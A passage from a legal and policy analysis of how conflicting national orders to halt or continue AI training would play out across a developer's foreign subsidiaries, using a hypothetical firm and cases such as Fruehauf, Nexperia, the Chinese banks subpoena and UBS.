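Suppose Pellworth, the invented developer, has 3,000 researchers in state B and 1,000 in state A, and 400 of those in A are foreign persons under A's law. A sends the parent company an identical letter about Pellworth's newest model. All 3,000 researchers in B lose access, even those who are citizens of A, because the letter covers destinations as well as people. The 400 foreign persons in A also lose access, which brings the total to 3,400 of the 4,000 researchers, or 85 per cent.

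Washington took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions. With the same delay, Pellworth would lose about 34,000 working days of access to the model. Much of the work could continue on an older model, just as Anthropic's staff could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. Pellworth could also identify which staff were restricted more easily than Anthropic could identify which customers were, because employers normally check their employees' right to work. It could keep the other 600 researchers connected, as long as shared software did not pass the model's answers to their restricted colleagues.

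If the letter named a model still in training, it could also disrupt the training. Only those 600 people could work on the model without a licence, and Pellworth could not send updated weights from A to its chips in B and C. A could forbid that transfer without a new theory of remote access, since sending weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export.

The letter would be weaker against a finished model whose weights were already in B. Lutnick's wording required a licence before an export or transfer. If scientists at Pellworth's subsidiary kept using a copy on the subsidiary's own machines, they would not be exporting the model from A or transferring it to anyone. The subsidiary could argue that it needed no licence, and A would have to write a broader order or press the parent company to make the subsidiary stop.

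## Can a parent company make a foreign subsidiary obey a halt?

A government that can reach only the parent company has to rely on the parent's control of its subsidiary. Subsidiaries usually comply, but the law of the subsidiary's own country may allow or even require its directors to refuse.

### From one board to the other

Suppose state A orders a parent company to halt a training run throughout its corporate group. The parent's board decides to comply and uses the parent's shareholder votes to instruct or replace the directors of the subsidiary in state B. The directors then tell the subsidiary's staff to stop work and shut down its chips.

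In daily business, a subsidiary's staff usually follow emailed instructions from head office without these formalities. The formal steps matter once somebody refuses, because an email from head office does not by itself bind the subsidiary's directors.

A halt order from country A may fail to stop a subsidiary in country B for several reasons. The parent's board may decide to fight the order in court. A court in B may take away the parent's voting rights in the subsidiary. The subsidiary's directors may refuse because B's law forbids them to obey, or because they think a halt would ruin the company. Even if the directors agree, the local managers may ignore their instructions.

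### Directors' duties in Britain

Britain's Companies Act 2006 lists the duties that directors owe to their own company. They must follow its constitution and use their powers only for their proper purposes (section 171). They must do what they consider, in good faith, most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, while taking into account employees, long-term consequences and other matters (section 172). They must also exercise independent judgment (section 173) and reasonable care, skill and diligence (section 174). Directors who shut down a subsidiary's data centre solely because the parent company told them to, without considering the effect on the subsidiary, could breach several of these duties.

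A formal instruction is much stronger. The model articles are the standard constitution for British private companies that don't write their own. They let shareholders direct the board to take or refrain from a specified action by special resolution, which needs 75 per cent of the votes. A parent that owns all the shares can pass the resolution in writing the same day. Directors who ignore it breach section 171, while following it is consistent with section 173, which lets them act as the constitution authorises.

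The parent can also remove directors by a simple majority under section 168, but only at a meeting where the directors may argue their case. Directors who want to stall can delay the meeting by up to seven weeks, taking 21 days to call it and scheduling it up to 28 days later. A parent can avoid this delay by writing into the subsidiary's articles that it may dismiss a director by letter. Under the model articles, it can also pass a written resolution appointing enough new directors to outvote the old ones.

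### Delaware and Germany

Many American companies incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988) that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders. But the directors may not knowingly make the subsidiary break the law, even if that would profit the parent.

Under German law, whether a parent can order a subsidiary to halt depends on the subsidiary's legal form. The managers of a GmbH, the usual form for a private company, must follow the shareholders' lawful instructions. The management board of an AG, or stock corporation, runs the company on its own responsibility. A parent can instruct that board only if the two companies have signed a control agreement, and even then the board can refuse an unlawful instruction. Without one, the parent would have to persuade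 the board to halt.

| Subsidiary | Can the parent instruct the directors? | How can it remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| UK private company, model articles | Yes, by special resolution | At a meeting, which directors can delay for up to seven weeks |
| Delaware corporation | Not by default, but directors must serve the parent's interests | Usually the same day, by written consent |
| German GmbH | Yes, by shareholder resolution | At any time, unless the articles require good cause |
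| German AG | Only under a control agreement | Through the supervisory board, for good cause |

### Stopping lawful work for a foreign government

If a foreign state orders a parent company to halt, the directors of its British subsidiary can usually stop the subsidiary's work too, even if that work is lawful and profitable, provided that the parent owns all the shares and the subsidiary is solvent. The only shareholder wants the work to stop, and stopping may also help the subsidiary. For example, the subsidiary might lose its funding if work continued and the foreign state froze the parent's bank accounts.

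The answer is less clear if the parent does not own all of the subsidiary's shares. Section 172 refers to the shareholders as a whole, and minority shareholders may ask a court to intervene if they lose money so that the parent can avoid a foreign fine. Directors must also consider creditors' interests once a company is insolvent or close to it, or probably heading for insolvent liquidation or administration, as the UK Supreme Court held in *BTI v Sequana* (2022). A subsidiary that abandons a training run while it still owes years of data-centre rent could reach that point.

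A parent's instruction does not excuse a breach of local law. If B has ordered the subsidiary to halt or to continue, its directors must obey even if the parent tells them to do the opposite, whether or not the parent is acting under orders from A. Shareholders cannot authorise a company to commit an offence, and many British statutes also punish directors who consent to one. These rules would apply to the directors of Google DeepMind's British company.

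### How an American embargo reached Canadian factories

During the Cold War, the United States used American parent companies to enforce a trade ban on their foreign subsidiaries. The ban, on trade with China, began in December 1950 and covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation* (Corcoran, 1968) describes how the US Treasury enforced it in Canada without taking action against a Canadian company. The Treasury warned the American shareholders that they would face penalties if the subsidiary made a forbidden sale. If the subsidiary wanted an exemption, its American owner had to apply for it.

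Corcoran doubted that the regulations allowed the Treasury to punish shareholders for a subsidiary's sales. No court settled the point, because companies gave in. They feared bad publicity and the loss of government contracts more than prosecution. Alcan, Canada's only aluminium smelter, turned down a million-dollar Chinese order during a recession in 1958, although its American shares were spread among thousands of people and no single parent controlled it.

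Canadian politicians seem not to have known about this for about seven years. In July 1958 Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, had to ask in Parliament when Washington had passed the law. A parent company could pass a halt on AI training to its subsidiary just as quietly. B's government can't order the subsidiary to continue if it doesn't know that the parent has told it to stop, though it would probably notice an idle data centre sooner than a lost export sale.

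### The Fruehauf trailers

In France, the same embargo failed. The Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned two-thirds of a French company that built truck trailers, and French investors owned the rest. The French company had agreed to make 60 trailers for Berliet, a French truck maker that planned to export them to China. After the US Treasury intervened, Fruehauf told the French company to cancel the contract.

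Berliet refused to release the French company from the contract and threatened to sue, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. Raoul Massardy, the company's president, resigned, and the French directors and shareholders took the dispute to the local commercial court. The court found that Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of the company's exports and that cancelling the contract could cost more than five million francs in damages. If the company collapsed, more than 600 people would lose their jobs.

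The court put the company under a temporary administrator and told him to complete the contract. The American owners appealed, arguing that judges should not override a company's majority. In May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment because the company's interests came before the personal interests of particular shareholders, even those in the majority. Corcoran found no evidence that the United States tried to prosecute the parent or its officers, although their subsidiary had plainly made a forbidden sale.

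The Detroit company had given the instruction that the US government wanted, and a foreign court had then taken over the decision. This outcome can suit a parent company, because it can show its own government that it tried to comply and does not have to break the subsidiary's contract.

Fruehauf's French shareholders could bring the case because they owned a third of the company. Corcoran suggested that Canada might require American-owned companies to have a substantial Canadian minority shareholding for this reason, though he doubted that such shareholders would know enough about individual sales to intervene. A wholly owned AI subsidiary would have no minority shareholders to bring such a case. French courts also require more than financial trouble before they appoint a provisional administrator. In a 2002 case about a subsidiary, the Paris Court of Appeal required irregularities that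 endangered the company or misconduct by its managers that harmed its interests, according to *Conditions de nomination d'un administrateur provisoire* (2003). A parent's order to abandon a valuable contract might meet that test.

The United States dropped most of this policy in December 1969, when it licensed American-owned foreign companies to sell most non-strategic goods to China, provided the goods did not come from the United States. As Corcoran noted in a follow-up, *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, it kept its claim to regulate those companies, and it made a similar claim in the 1982 pipeline dispute.

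### Nexperia's two rebellions

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese electronics company Wingtech, shows how a corporate group can split when two governments and their courts support different managers. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and sells more than 110 billion components a year, many of them simple chips for cars. It makes silicon wafers, the discs that carry the chips, in Europe and relies heavily on a factory in Dongguan, China, to cut and package them. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

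On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He said he had signs that Zhang was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a Chinese company that Zhang owned. People close to the case told Bloomberg that the plans included shipping machines out of Germany and Britain (*Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025)). The minister's order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. It covered 30 entities worldwide, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*.

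The Dutch government said in *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) that ordinary production could continue and that the minister could block or reverse harmful decisions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) observed that the Act does not explain this power to reverse decisions.

A Dutch court acted separately, at the request of Nexperia's chief legal officer. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles company disputes, suspended Zhang on 1 October without first hearing from Wingtech, and upheld the suspension on 7 October. It appointed a new director with a decisive vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Wingtech's side still owned those shares but could no longer vote with them. The court's reasons included very large wafer orders that Nexperia had placed with a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang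 had a stake.

By then China had retaliated. From 4 October it barred Nexperia from exporting certain goods from China, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. On 18 October the Chinese unit sent employees a letter telling them to follow local management. It called itself an independent legal entity, Digitimes reported, and said staff could disregard any instruction its own legal representative had not authorised. This included emails and invitations to online meetings from the Netherlands, according to IO+.

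The Dutch company's Chinese subsidiary would now not obey it. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), head office accused the Chinese entities of taking the corporate seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts, directing customers to pay into them and refusing to pay for wafers. Chinese companies use the seals to authenticate contracts and official filings. These accusations come from one side of a bitter dispute, but the Chinese unit confirmed in its own letter that it had stopped taking orders from head office.

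Neither half of the company could easily supply customers alone. Head office cut wafer shipments to China, though it denied stopping them and sold some wafers directly to customers. China's export ban kept finished chips from leaving the country. A Dutch order meant to keep chips available had contributed to the scarcity, and carmakers feared serious shortages.

China began to exempt some exports after a trade deal with the United States, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. He described this as a constructive step, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025). But the court's measures stayed in force, and the split continued. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* described a severely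 disrupted production chain and many financial and legal disputes.

Chinese courts have since strengthened Wingtech's position. In August 2026 a Dongguan court froze about $300 million of Nexperia's assets. In early November Nexperia sued in the Netherlands, seeking an estimated $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese unit, as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

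On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a Chinese lawsuit and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Most of these obligations carry penalties of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The officials the court appointed to run Nexperia say its Chinese subsidiaries are effectively separate and under Wingtech's control. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them.

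After more than a year, Dutch court orders had decided who controlled Nexperia's head office but had not restored that office's control over Dongguan. The local managers had the factory, the workforce and the company seals, and Chinese authorities were not going to help a Dutch administrator remove them.

### Passwords and payroll

A parent company has quicker ways to halt a foreign subsidiary's AI work than voting its shares. The subsidiary's researchers may log in through the parent's identity system, fetch model weights from its servers and rent chips through its cloud account. An administrator at head office can end that access in minutes without consulting the subsidiary's directors. Anthropic used this kind of control in its worldwide shutdown in June 2026, when it had AWS withdraw its models in every region.

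Withholding pay is a slower way to apply pressure, because staff feel the loss only on payday. The subsidiary may also still owe the wages, since it is their employer. In mid-October 2025 rumours spread among Nexperia's Chinese staff that head office had cut off their pay and system access, according to a timeline by Caixin Global (2025). Head office said that both were continuing as usual (DealStreetAsia's *Nexperia says Chinese unit operating as usual amid tensions with the Netherlands*). The Chinese unit promised to pay salaries and bonuses itself, which would have made any threat to stop paying them much weaker.

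These tools are much better for stopping work than for keeping it going. A parent can lock researchers out of a model, but it can't use access controls to make them train one. A court in B can appoint an administrator to keep the subsidiary working, but the administrator needs access to whatever the work requires. The administrator in the Fruehauf case could finish the trailers because the factory and its workers were in France. If an AI subsidiary's weights and chips were all in A, an administrator in B would control the office, but the staff could not log in.

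A parent has less control over a subsidiary that has its own machines and a local copy of the weights. The subsidiary's engineers can change the passwords and disconnect the data centre from the group's network. If they do this before head office acts, the parent loses its remote control. Trying to regain it could also be a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to deliberately impair a computer without authority, so engineers at head office could face prosecution if they shut down a British subsidiary's servers after its directors had withdrawn permission. Unlike Nexperia's Dongguan factory, which needed a steady supply of wafers, a data centre can keep running a finished model with the chips and weights it already has, as long as it has electricity and working equipment.

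### Pellworth's subsidiary

Suppose Pellworth is training a model on all 100,000 of its chips when A orders the group to stop. The parent shuts down its 60,000 chips in A and stops using the 15,000 it rents in C. The other 25,000 belong to Pellworth Research Ltd. in B, where company law is the same as in Britain. The subsidiary has adopted the model articles, and its three directors are an executive of the parent who lives in A and two scientists who live in B.

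If B has issued no order, the parent should be able to force a halt quickly. It signs a special resolution telling the board to halt. If the two scientists refuse, the parent appoints two more of its own executives by written resolution, and the board votes three to two to switch off the chips. If the articles had prevented new appointments, the scientists could have held out for up to seven weeks before the parent removed them at a meeting. In that time, 25,000 chips can do as much computing as the whole group does in about 12 days.

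If B orders the subsidiary to continue, the parent can still pass its resolution, but the resolution gives the directors no defence in B's courts, and any new directors would be under the same order. The parent's best remaining option is to lock the 3,000 researchers in B out of its systems before they can prepare. This would disrupt their work if they depended on code and data stored in A. But copies of the finished models' weights are in B, and if a recent checkpoint is there too, the subsidiary could resume the training run at about a quarter of the original speed.

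If the parent's appointees on the board tried to obstruct this, B could ask a court to suspend them, as the Dutch court suspended Zhang, or use its own emergency powers. B might have avoided the fight by requiring a proxy board of approved local directors before the crisis began. Either way, the new managers would need money, and if the parent had been paying the subsidiary's bills from A, B's government might have to cover the salaries and electricity itself.

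## What do courts do when obeying one state breaks another's law?

A company that cannot obey two governments at once can ask a court to overturn one of the orders, or it can disobey one and ask a court not to punish it. Governments sometimes settle the conflict first, as the United States and Switzerland did over the bank UBS in 2009. When they don't, most of the guidance comes from American court cases about oil, bank records and vitamin C.

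### Foreign sovereign compulsion

In January 1960 a new company, Interamerican Refining, began processing cheap Venezuelan oil in New Jersey. Venezuela's government disliked its low prices and one of its main shareholders, who had held office under an earlier junta. In March, Venezuelan officials summoned two American companies that produced oil in the country and told them not to let any of it reach Interamerican. The companies obeyed. Interamerican ran short of oil, shut down in August and later sued both companies for an illegal boycott, claiming triple damages.

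In *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.* (1970), the oil companies won without a trial. Judge Wright held that compulsion by a foreign government is a complete defence to a claim under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. The law applies to people and companies but not to foreign states, and a company that has to obey a state or stop trading there is in effect carrying out the state's own act. Without the defence, Wright reasoned, American companies abroad would have to choose which of the two countries to do business in.

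The foreign government must have given an order. Neither permission nor a general policy that leaves the company a choice is enough. But the order doesn't have to be in writing. Interamerican argued that a spoken instruction had no force under Venezuelan law, and Wright refused to consider the point because, under the act of state doctrine, American courts do not judge the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory.

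The defence also requires a serious penalty for disobedience. Venezuela could suspend an oil company's right to ship oil abroad, and that August it suspended one of the two suppliers for breaking its sales rules. Wright also stressed that neither company had asked for the ban. A company may lose the defence if it persuades a foreign government to order what the company already wanted to do.

Finally, the company must have obeyed the order inside the territory of the state that gave it. Wright only implied this limit, but American competition authorities state it outright and don't accept the defence for conduct inside the United States.

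### Comity

Compulsion excuses a company either completely or not at all. Comity, the respect a court gives to another state's laws and interests without being obliged to defer to them, is more flexible.

In *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a Swiss holding company was suing to recover property that the American government had seized under wartime powers. The trial judge ordered it to produce records from its Swiss bank, but Swiss authorities forbade this, and disclosure would have broken Swiss criminal law. The company produced more than 190,000 documents but could not produce them all, so the judge dismissed its claim. The Supreme Court held that the judge could demand the records despite Swiss law, but should not have penalized the company by dismissing its claim, because Swiss law prevented full compliance and the company had tried in good faith to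 comply.

After a plane crash in Iowa in 1980, people hurt in it sued two French aircraft makers. The makers wanted the plaintiffs to gather evidence through an international treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention, before using American procedures. They also relied on a French blocking statute, a law that forbids people or companies to comply with specified foreign laws or orders. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the treaty nor the French law took away an American judge's power to order the evidence. Instead, the judge should consider the facts of each case, including:

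- how important the information is to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it; and
- whether refusing the request would harm American interests more than granting it would harm the other country's.

The Court did not say how much weight each factor deserves. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in part, warned that judges asked to balance interests would tend to favour their own country's procedures. The Transnational Litigation Blog concludes that all his warnings have come true and that the treaty is now nearly irrelevant in American courts. Congress has since added a separate comity test, in the CLOUD Act of 2018, that applies to some demands for data held abroad.

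Under *Hartford Fire*, the 1993 reinsurance decision, American judges look for a true conflict before balancing the two countries' interests. There is no true conflict if the company could have obeyed both countries, so judges often don't reach the balancing stage. They must therefore establish what the foreign law requires, which foreign governments may have reasons to exaggerate.

American buyers of vitamin C accused two Chinese exporters of fixing prices and won a judgment of about $148 million. The exporters and China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required the coordination. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the ministry's statement as conclusive and threw out the judgment. In 2018 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that judges should give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law but may also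 look at other evidence. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical* explains that the appeals court had ignored China's statement to the World Trade Organization that it no longer administered vitamin C exports.

The Second Circuit reconsidered the evidence in 2021 and, by two votes to one, reached the same result, finding a true conflict and dismissing the claims on grounds of comity. According to Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021), the exporters did not have to show that China would have punished them for disobeying. A company whose government issues firm commands but rarely enforces them would therefore do better to plead comity than compulsion. Jones Day expects the ruling to help companies facing two countries' conflicting demands well beyond competition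 law. *Divined Comity*, a law-review critique of the decision, proposes asking the executive branch whether it thinks a true conflict exists. That might help a judge interpret an obscure foreign regulation, but in a halt case the executive may itself want the foreign order ignored.

### The Restatement's rules on conflicting commands

American judges also consult the Restatement of Foreign Relations Law, an influential but non-binding summary by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the territorial rule in its 1987 third edition, a state generally could not require anyone to do something in another country that was illegal there, or to refrain from doing something there that the country's law required. Within its own territory, a state could enforce its commands even against a foreigner whose government had ordered the opposite.

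Applied to AI, this rule would let state A switch off chips on its own territory regardless of what state B had ordered, but A could not forbid work in B that B's law required. The rule would resolve many conflicts between a halt order and an order to continue, but it would also let B shield any training run on its territory by ordering it to continue.

The fourth edition, published in 2018, gives judges more discretion. They may excuse a violation or reduce its penalty if another state's law compelled the violation and the person was likely to face severe sanctions for disobeying that law and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The following year the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, cited this provision, as the American Law Institute's *DC Circuit Court Cites Foreign Relations 4th* notes, in a case that the companies lost.

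### Fines of $50,000 a day

The companies were three Chinese banks, reportedly the Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank (Zagaris, 2019). American investigators believed that a front company had used them to launder money for North Korea and help finance its nuclear weapons programme. In December 2017 the US Justice Department served all three with subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. The government did not accuse the banks of wrongdoing.

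Chinese law allowed the banks to release the records only through the two countries' treaty on helping each other with criminal investigations. The Justice Department refused to use it. Over ten years it had sent China 50 treaty requests for bank records, and 35 of them had produced no relevant records. China's Ministry of Justice wrote to the trial judge, Beryl Howell, promising to handle a request promptly. She said she had never before received a letter directly from a foreign government about a pending case.

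Everyone agreed there was a true conflict, so Howell weighed the factors. The records were in China and the banks had acted in good faith, which favoured the banks. But the investigation depended on the records, the request was specific, and using the treaty seemed unlikely to produce them. Howell gave most weight to the American interest in stopping a nuclear weapons programme. She thought China was unlikely to punish the banks severely, partly because she found no example of a state-owned Chinese company being punished that way for obeying a foreign court, and partly because the Chinese government owned much of the banks.

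Howell ordered the banks to comply. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, none did, and the government asked for a fine of $50,000 a day against each. Howell held them in contempt for disobeying her order and imposed the fines, but suspended them during an appeal. The D.C. Circuit upheld her decision in *In re Sealed Case* on 30 July 2019. It called the case hard and admitted that Americans would be affronted if a foreign court ordered someone to break American law on American soil.

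The D.C. Circuit's own earlier case law had favoured the banks. In 1987 it refused to let a judge punish a foreign bank for obeying the secrecy laws of another country where it had a branch. The Chinese banks arguably had a better case, because a bank can close a foreign branch but, as Howell observed, "a Chinese bank cannot leave China". The D.C. Circuit distinguished the 1987 case mainly because it concerned ordinary law enforcement, not national security.

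One of the three banks had no branch in the United States, but its accounts at American banks, which it needed for dollar payments, gave the court power over it, according to Justia's *In re: Sealed Case* (2019). The government could also have moved to cut the bank off from those accounts, and losing access to dollars would have hurt the bank far more than the fine. Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas for records located* (2019) reported that the government had not done so by August 2019. An AI developer that depends on American chips has a similar weakness.

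### English practice

English judges take a similar approach to evidence. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), an Iranian bank was suing the British government over sanctions and said that revealing its customers' names would break Iranian criminal law. The Court of Appeal held that foreign law cannot stop an English court from ordering disclosure. A judge should weigh the importance of the documents against the actual risk of prosecution abroad, and may reduce that risk by limiting who sees the documents. The bank had to disclose the names, but only to a restricted group.

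English criminal law is stricter about excuses. Duress normally requires a threat of death or serious injury, so a director who broke a British halt order could not use the threat of a foreign fine as a defence. A judge could still consider the threat when sentencing her, much as the American court in *Rogers* should have considered the Swiss company's good faith.

### From documents to halt orders

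These cases mostly concern evidence that a court wanted or sales that had already happened. A halt order controls what a company does from then on, and the government that issues it will usually want the company to comply within hours. The American authorities waited more than a year and a half between serving the subpoenas on the Chinese banks and winning the appeal. The vitamin C litigation began in 2005 and was still going in 2021. A training run would normally have finished long before a final judgment.

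The interim decision about what the developer must do while the case continues would therefore matter most. A judge might prefer to pause the training run, because a developer can resume from a saved checkpoint but can't recover every copy of a model once its weights have leaked. That reasoning is weaker for a model already in use. If B's hospitals rely on it, switching it off for a week could do harm that a later judgment couldn't undo.

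National security is another difficulty. Both Howell and the appeals court were reluctant to second-guess the American government's view of the danger from North Korea. A government that halts a frontier model will probably say that the model could help attackers or escape control, and much of its evidence may be secret. Judges can still reject a national-security order if it exceeds the government's legal powers, as they did with the TikTok orders in 2020. They are much less likely to find that the government has overstated the danger.

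Judges in B will probably defer to B's government in the same way. If A says a training run could cause a catastrophe and B says the same run is vital to its defence, each country's courts may accept their own government's assessment. The Chinese banks' case did not fully test this, because China had a general interest in bank secrecy but did not claim that its security depended on withholding the records at issue.

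### Pleading an order to continue

A developer that disobeyed A's halt because B ordered the same work to continue can easily show a true conflict. It can also borrow Wright's argument. If A punishes companies for obeying B's law in B, they may have to leave one of the two countries, which A may not have intended when it passed a law on dangerous AI.

B's government can support the plea with a letter explaining its order. After the vitamin C litigation, an American judge would take the letter seriously but compare it with B's other statements. If B's technology minister had told an international summit that compliance was voluntary, the plea could fail.

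A's best reply is that accepting the plea would make its halt orders easy to defeat. Any country that wanted to attract AI companies could promise to order them to continue whenever another government told them to stop. Developers would have a reason to ask for such orders, and a court might not find out that they had. Wright was also interpreting a competition statute. A court can decide years later who should pay for the financial damage from a boycott, but a dangerous training run might do damage that nobody could repair. A's legislature could settle the matter by stating in the law that a foreign order is no excuse.

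If A orders a halt and B orders the work to continue, the developer's plea that it was obeying B should fail for work done in A, since B has no right to control data centres there. The plea deserves more weight for work done only in B, though a court in A will probably reject it if A's government shows that the danger could reach A. Even then, B's order may reduce the punishment. For that, the developer should have told both governments about the conflict at once, asked for exemptions and stopped everything that B had not ordered it to continue.

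### Pellworth in A's courts

Suppose again that A has halted a Pellworth training run, B has ordered the subsidiary to continue it, and only the 25,000 chips in B are still working. A's government asks a court to hold the parent in contempt. If A's judges follow American practice, they might adapt the factors like this:

| Factor | Pellworth's circumstances | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 25,000 chips could still finish the model, though more slowly | A's government |
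| Specificity | The order names one training run and leaves other AI work alone | A's government |
| Location | The remaining chips and most of the scientists are in B | Pellworth |
| Alternatives | A asked B to halt the run, and B refused | A's government |
| National interests | A fears a catastrophe; B wants the research | A's government, in A's courts |
| Hardship | B can prosecute the subsidiary and its directors | Pellworth, especially if B has enforced such orders before |
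| Good faith | The parent reported the conflict and stopped all other work on the run | Pellworth, mainly on the penalty |

A's government would probably win. If its order had covered all of Pellworth's AI research, or if it had never approached B, the result would be less certain.

A court order against the parent company might not stop the subsidiary's chips from running. American courts do not hold a party in civil contempt for failing to do something it cannot do, unless it caused that inability itself. The parent would have to show that it had used its votes, instructed the directors and cut off the subsidiary's access to the parent's systems. If a court in B had then suspended its voting rights, the parent might have nothing left to try. If the parent still had some control and chose not to use it, the American judge could fine it.

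The fine would have to be much larger than the Chinese banks' fines. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the chips in B do $50,000 worth of computing every hour. At the 2019 rate, a day's fine would cost Pellworth about as much as one hour of training.

In B's courts, the subsidiary could argue the opposite, that it stopped because A had ordered a halt. Compulsion would be a weak defence, because the subsidiary would have obeyed A's order on B's territory. When B's judges weighed comity, the chips' location would now count against Pellworth, and the judges would probably put B's interest in the research first.

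The Pellworth executive who sits on both boards may be safest resigning from the subsidiary's board before it votes. A judge in either country could see her resignation as a good-faith attempt to avoid the conflict, and she would give up little because the two scientists on the board could outvote her.

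## How did UBS escape conflicting US and Swiss demands in 2009?

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, escaped because the two governments changed what they demanded of it. In February 2009, a Swiss regulator ordered UBS to give some client files to US authorities. In July, the Swiss government prepared to seize the rest so that UBS could not release them. In August, it agreed with Washington on a lawful way to hand over some of those remaining files, so no American judge had to decide which country's law UBS should break.

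### Why UBS could not obey both countries

In 2001 UBS joined a reporting programme run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. Some UBS managers and bankers then helped American clients hide their accounts behind sham companies. The US Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* describes charges alleging that UBS bankers travelled to the United States about 3,800 times in 2004 alone to discuss clients' Swiss accounts.

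In July 2008 the IRS served UBS with a John Doe summons, which demands records about taxpayers whose names the IRS does not yet know. It covered accounts in Switzerland that Americans had held between 2002 and 2007 and that UBS had not reported. UBS employees who complied would have broken three Swiss laws, which the Government of Switzerland set out in a brief to the American court:

| Swiss law | What it forbids | Convictions |
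|---|---|---|
| Banking Act, Article 47 | Revealing clients' banking information | 48 since 1993 |
| Criminal Code, Article 271 | Performing official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission | 29 since 1984 |
| Criminal Code, Article 273 | Giving business secrets to foreign authorities or companies | 26 since 1984 |

Each offence could bring up to three years in prison. UBS could also prove the danger of prosecution more easily than the Chinese banks could a decade later. In its brief, UBS (2009) cited a bank executive in Basel who had received a three-month sentence the previous week for giving information to German tax inspectors.

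The IRS had a lawful way to get some of the files. A 1996 treaty let it ask the Swiss tax authority for information needed to prevent "tax fraud or the like". Swiss officials would collect the records, and the clients could appeal to a Swiss court. But Swiss law distinguished tax fraud, which involves deception such as forged documents, from tax evasion, which can consist simply of not declaring income. The treaty did not cover ordinary evasion. The IRS had been making only about three requests a year.

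### The first 255 clients

In July 2008 the IRS made a treaty request for data on a narrow group of accounts held through offshore companies. On 8 December prosecutors told UBS that they would start the process of indicting it unless they received client data quickly, according to *2C_127/2010* (2011), a judgment of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht). A week later American officials told the Swiss government that the treaty procedure was taking too long. The government asked its banking regulator to do whatever was necessary to prevent charges.

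On 17 February 2009 US prosecutors threatened to charge UBS immediately. The next day the Swiss regulator, by then called FINMA, ordered UBS to hand over 285 files on 255 clients. FINMA itself delivered them to the American embassy that evening, so the Americans got the files and UBS had obeyed a Swiss order. The clients had no standing in FINMA's procedure and could not object beforehand.

In return, UBS got a deferred prosecution agreement. The Justice Department charged it with conspiring to defraud the United States, but suspended the case for at least 18 months and promised to drop it if UBS met the terms. UBS agreed to stop serving American clients from Switzerland and to pay $780 million. About $380 million of the payment was profit from that business, and the rest made up for lost tax, according to Crook's *Swiss Bank settles U.S. tax charges*.

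### The other 52,000 accounts

On 19 February, one day after the deal, the American government sued UBS in Miami to enforce the John Doe summons. It wanted the names behind as many as 52,000 accounts, which had held about $14.8 billion in the mid-2000s, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Asks Court to Enforce Summons*. The deferred prosecution agreement had allowed for this suit. If UBS disobeyed a court order to hand over the files, prosecutors could treat that as a breach of the agreement and revive the criminal case.

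UBS told the court that it faced a true conflict and that diplomats should resolve it. To show good faith, it had searched its American records and given the IRS information on 1,351 wire transfers. It had also asked clients for permission to disclose their accounts, and just over 75 had signed. The Swiss government argued that the summons bypassed a treaty the United States had signed.

On 1 July the Swiss government authorised its justice department to forbid UBS to hand over client information and, if necessary, to seize documents or restrict access to the bank's computer systems. Six days later it warned the Miami court that it might take "effective control of the data at UBS", as quoted in Swissinfo's *Government takes action in UBS files case*. UBS would then "by no means be in a position to comply" with an American order, according to the Federal Office of Justice's *Swiss Law Prohibits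 Handing Over Client Information* (2009).

A seizure would have given UBS a better defence against contempt than a prohibition alone, because the bank could have said that the Swiss government had taken the files and made compliance impossible.

Swiss secrecy law had not changed between February, when the authorities set it aside, and July. But the new demand was far larger, and giving way the first time had ended the conflict for only a day.

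### The August settlement

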